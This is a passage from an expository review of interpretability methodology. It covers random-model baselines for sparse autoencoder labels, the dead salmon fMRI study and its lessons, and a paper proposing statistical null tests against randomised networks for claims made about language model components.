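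Many labels were less accurate than that. One latent in a randomised model responded to "tasks", but its label referred to "tasks, responsibilities or jobs". Another responded to the letters "lat" in "latimes" and in the surname "Dovlatov", but its label mentioned nouns and adjectives about places, people, organisations, time and concepts. A third responded to "Stark", as in Tony Stark and Starkville, but its label described people or entities with authority over something. The trained model also had a latent whose strongest tokens were nearly all the word "Development", but whose label was about economic concepts and business.

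Heap and colleagues also measured how many different tokens activate a latent, and this did separate the models. If token i accounts for a share pᵢ of the latent's activity in its strongest examples, the entropy is

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

The entropy H is 0 for a latent that responds to a single token and 3 for one that responds equally to eight. Entropy rose from layer to layer in the trained models, but it was generally lower in the random models and did not rise in this way. Some latents in the trained models responded to many different tokens and still had accurate labels, which was uncommon in the random models. Heap and colleagues therefore conclude only that an average label score can't show whether SAEs find anything real in trained models, not that SAEs find nothing real there.

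### SAEs with random parts

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained model and randomised part of the SAE instead. In one baseline, the latents' directions were random and stayed fixed during training. In a second, the directions could move, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. In a third, the weights that determine when each latent responds were random and fixed.

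One study tested labels for 200 latents from each SAE. GPT-4o-mini wrote each label from up to 15 of the passages that activated the latent most strongly. A second copy then used the label to predict which of 100 passages activated the latent, when half of them did. The baselines scored 0.87 on this test, and fully trained SAEs scored 0.90. When a classifier had to recognise a concept from a single latent, the scores were 0.69 and 0.72.

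A test of causal effects replaces, for example, some of the latents for "Paris" with their values for "Tokyo". The edit succeeds if the model's output then places Paris in Japan but is still correct on other questions about Paris, such as which language people speak there. The baselines scored 0.73 on this test, and trained SAEs scored 0.72.

The baselines in these headline comparisons were less random than they sound, because the ones that did best could still move their directions. Korznikov and colleagues used 73,728 latents in a space of 2,304 dimensions, where the closest random direction to a given target has a similarity to it of about 0.10. If that direction can turn until its similarity to its starting point falls to 0.8, its similarity to the target can rise to about 0.68, so these baselines could still learn a lot.

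The strict baselines did noticeably worse on some tests, so those tests can detect severe randomisation. With completely fixed directions, the causal score was between 0.57 and 0.62. With fixed response weights, only about 30% of latents had a label score above 0.7. But even fixed random directions matched the trained SAE at recognising a concept at one setting, with a score of 0.70, probably because almost any concept will correlate with some of the tens of thousands of latents.

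Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial data from 3,200 known features. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, all four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance. Three recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, nearly all of them common, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. An accurate label can therefore describe a latent that doesn't correspond to any real feature.

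None of this tests whether a label predicts a causal effect. In the Paris test, an algorithm chooses which latents to change without using their labels. In a direct test, someone would read only a latent's label, predict how strengthening that latent will change the model's output, and then check the prediction against predictions made from other latents' labels.

Labeling neurons by the passages that activate them most could easily get their effect backwards. The two neurons that Shilov and colleagues found in Llama lower the probability of the word "fraction". If they are most active in passages about fractions, someone who reads those passages will probably label them "fractions" and expect them to make the word more likely.

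### What the salmon study showed

In 2009, Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A type of analysis common at the time found voxels whose activity seemed to follow the task, because it did not correct for multiple comparisons. If an experimenter tests 50,000 voxels and accepts a false-positive rate of one in 1,000 for each, about 50 will look active by chance.

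The study showed that a standard analysis could falsely detect brain activity in a salmon, and that researchers should correct for the number of tests. It did not show that fMRI can't measure brain activity, or that any particular published result was false. Poldrack's criticism of reverse inference is a separate issue, because it applies even when the activity is real.

Taylor, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) point out in *Go Figure* that correction also pushes real effects below the threshold. In one of their examples, the usual picture of a group result shows a single active area, in the right parietal lobe. When they also display the weaker responses, more faintly, the activity looks much more symmetrical. Someone who saw only the first picture might give the function too narrow a name, such as "right-sided attention".

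### The dead salmons of AI interpretability

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability researchers have a similar problem. In the paper, a "dead salmon" is a system that is known to lack the relevant mechanism, but for which a full analysis still produces an explanation.

Its own demonstration uses a version of BERT with random weights. The researchers fed it 300 sentences from film reviews, averaged its activations over each sentence, and reduced each layer to its principal components. Several components correlated significantly with whether the review was positive, but the researchers deliberately didn't correct for multiple tests and don't expect the correlations to stay significant if corrected. They also trained a classifier on each layer, and it predicted the sentiment better than chance.

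The classifier's success is harder to dismiss because a random network, unlike the dead salmon shown photographs, carries information about the review it is given. It turns "awful" into the same vector every time, and a classifier can learn to associate that vector with negative sentiment. The sentiment is present in the activations even though the network never learned to compute it.

#### Four ways to fail

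The paper distinguishes four problems that people often group together as unreliability. The last column gives an example of each from attempts to find functional modules.

| Problem | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | The result varies with the seed, data or settings, or lacks a statistical correction | A latent appears with one random seed but not the next |
| Misspecification | Even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits badly | Ten components can't describe the activity of a large model |
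| Non-identifiability | Several incompatible explanations fit equally well | ICA can't choose between rotations of Gaussian sources |
| Mismatch between measurement and claim | The researcher measures one thing and claims another | Correlated activity counts as proof of a shared function |

The random-BERT demonstration combines estimation error with a mismatch between measurement and claim. The paper regards non-identifiability as the deeper problem. It treats an explanation e as a simplified model that should answer questions q about the network, and defines its average error as

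L(e) = E[D(network's answer to q, e's answer to q)]

where D measures how much the two answers differ. The explanation is identifiable if only one candidate has the lowest error.

Switching off units in a network can fail to show which unit explains its output. In a small example, a network has an input X, which is 0 or 1. Two internal units, A and B, each copy X, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. If a researcher switches off B, the output still equals X, so A seems to explain the network. Switching off A instead makes B seem to explain it. Preferring the simpler explanation doesn't help, because both are equally simple.

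A different intervention shows that both units are involved. If the researcher forces A to be 1 while X is 0, the output becomes 1, which an explanation involving only B can't predict. Forcing B to be 1 in the same way rules out an explanation involving only A. It would therefore have been wrong to name A "the unit that computes the output" after the first experiment.

#### Testing against random networks

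The paper's practical advice is to repeat the whole analysis on comparison networks that lack the structure in question. If B such networks are available, the p-value is

p = (1 + number of comparison networks that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

Twenty networks are enough for a p-value below 0.05, since 1/21 ≈ 0.048. The researchers used 100 in each of three experiments with simple classifiers or regressions:

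| What the activations had to predict | Better than guessing or a simple baseline? | Better than random networks? |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews, BERT | Yes, at every layer | Not significantly at any layer |
| Parts of speech, BERT | Yes | Only in the middle layers |
| Latitude and longitude of places, Pythia-160M | Yes | Yes, in the final layers |

In the last experiment, the comparison networks kept the trained token vectors. These vectors alone explained about 45% of the variation in the places' coordinates. Random layers reduced this to about 38%. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones at first and clearly better by the end.

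The sentiment score can't show whether BERT represents sentiment, because word counts alone already predict sentiment fairly well.

Besides randomising all the weights, researchers can randomise a single block of layers, shuffle the labels, use a partly trained model or rotate the activations at random. Each method tests something different, and a poor choice can make the test useless. For example, token-wise ICA finds the same time courses after a rotation, so a rotated network would match the original perfectly. That comparison could show only whether the individual units matter.

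#### Objections

The paper addresses five alternative views. One is that better methods will solve these problems without a new statistical framework. The paper responds that many of the proposed improvements, such as random baselines, are statistical controls that researchers have introduced case by case.

According to the paper, even if a network runs one true algorithm, as some believe, researchers would still need evidence that singles it out. The paper treats simplicity as a useful guide for choosing between explanations that fit equally well, but the example with A and B shows that simplicity can leave a tie.

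A fourth view is that explanations are descriptive statistics of a network. According to the paper, this is adequate for observations, but claims that a component carries out a step need interventions. Finally, some engineers judge an explanation only by whether it is useful. Much of this view is right, according to the paper, but a test of usefulness also needs a baseline.

It exempts exploratory work, whose purpose is to suggest hypotheses. Most task-free mapping of language models could qualify for this exemption, which seems fair for the maps themselves. But once a researcher names a component after a function, the name is a hypothesis that needs a test.

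The paper supports the use of comparison networks better than it supports the claim that non-identifiability is the root of most failures. All three of its experiments concern what a comparison network can explain. Its evidence for non-identifiability is a two-unit example and earlier studies, many of them of small networks. The paper also acknowledges that nobody knows in general which interventions would distinguish between competing explanations in a large model.

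### Which remedies transfer, and what only models allow

Shared atlases would work well within a single model, because its units are the same in every study. If researchers published a standard set of components for an open model, others could report how much a new group of units overlaps with each component before giving the group a new name. An atlas for one model can't be applied directly to a separately trained model, so researchers would have to compare how groups in the two models respond to the same text, as Liu, Ning and colleagues did with their fingerprints.

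The Dice coefficient also transfers, but the spin test doesn't, because units have no positions on a surface. The nearest equivalent is to shuffle units within each layer while matching their typical activation size. The size of the overlap is then more informative than its p-value, because even a small overlap can easily be statistically significant. Two random groups of 100 units out of 9,216 share about one unit on average, so sharing five would be very unlikely by chance, even though the other 95 units in each group would differ.

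Null models are more powerful for language models than for brains, because a researcher can randomise a model's weights and repeat the analysis in minutes, which is impossible with the connections in a volunteer's brain. The researcher should also repeat the naming step on the randomised model. If a random version of GPT-2 also yields a component that would be labelled "French", the label probably reflects the vocabulary of French text rather than something GPT-2 has learned.

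Models also allow much more thorough tests of a name. Suppose a researcher has labelled a component "names of rivers". Before looking at any further activity, the researcher could write down what the label predicts for each of these cases:

| Case | Prediction if the label is right | What a failure would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Rivers that were not among the strongest examples | Active | The label is too broad |
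| Lakes, and the word "river" without a name | Inactive | The label is too narrow |
| A large random sample of text | Active almost only at river names | The strongest examples were not typical |
| The same sentences in randomised networks | No equally good match | The label describes the text |
| Strengthening the component while the model writes | River names become more likely | The component has a different effect, or none |

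Brain researchers can attempt the first two with carefully chosen stimuli, but a volunteer can see only a few hundred in a session. Researchers can run a model on millions of sentences and change one word at a time while keeping everything else identical.
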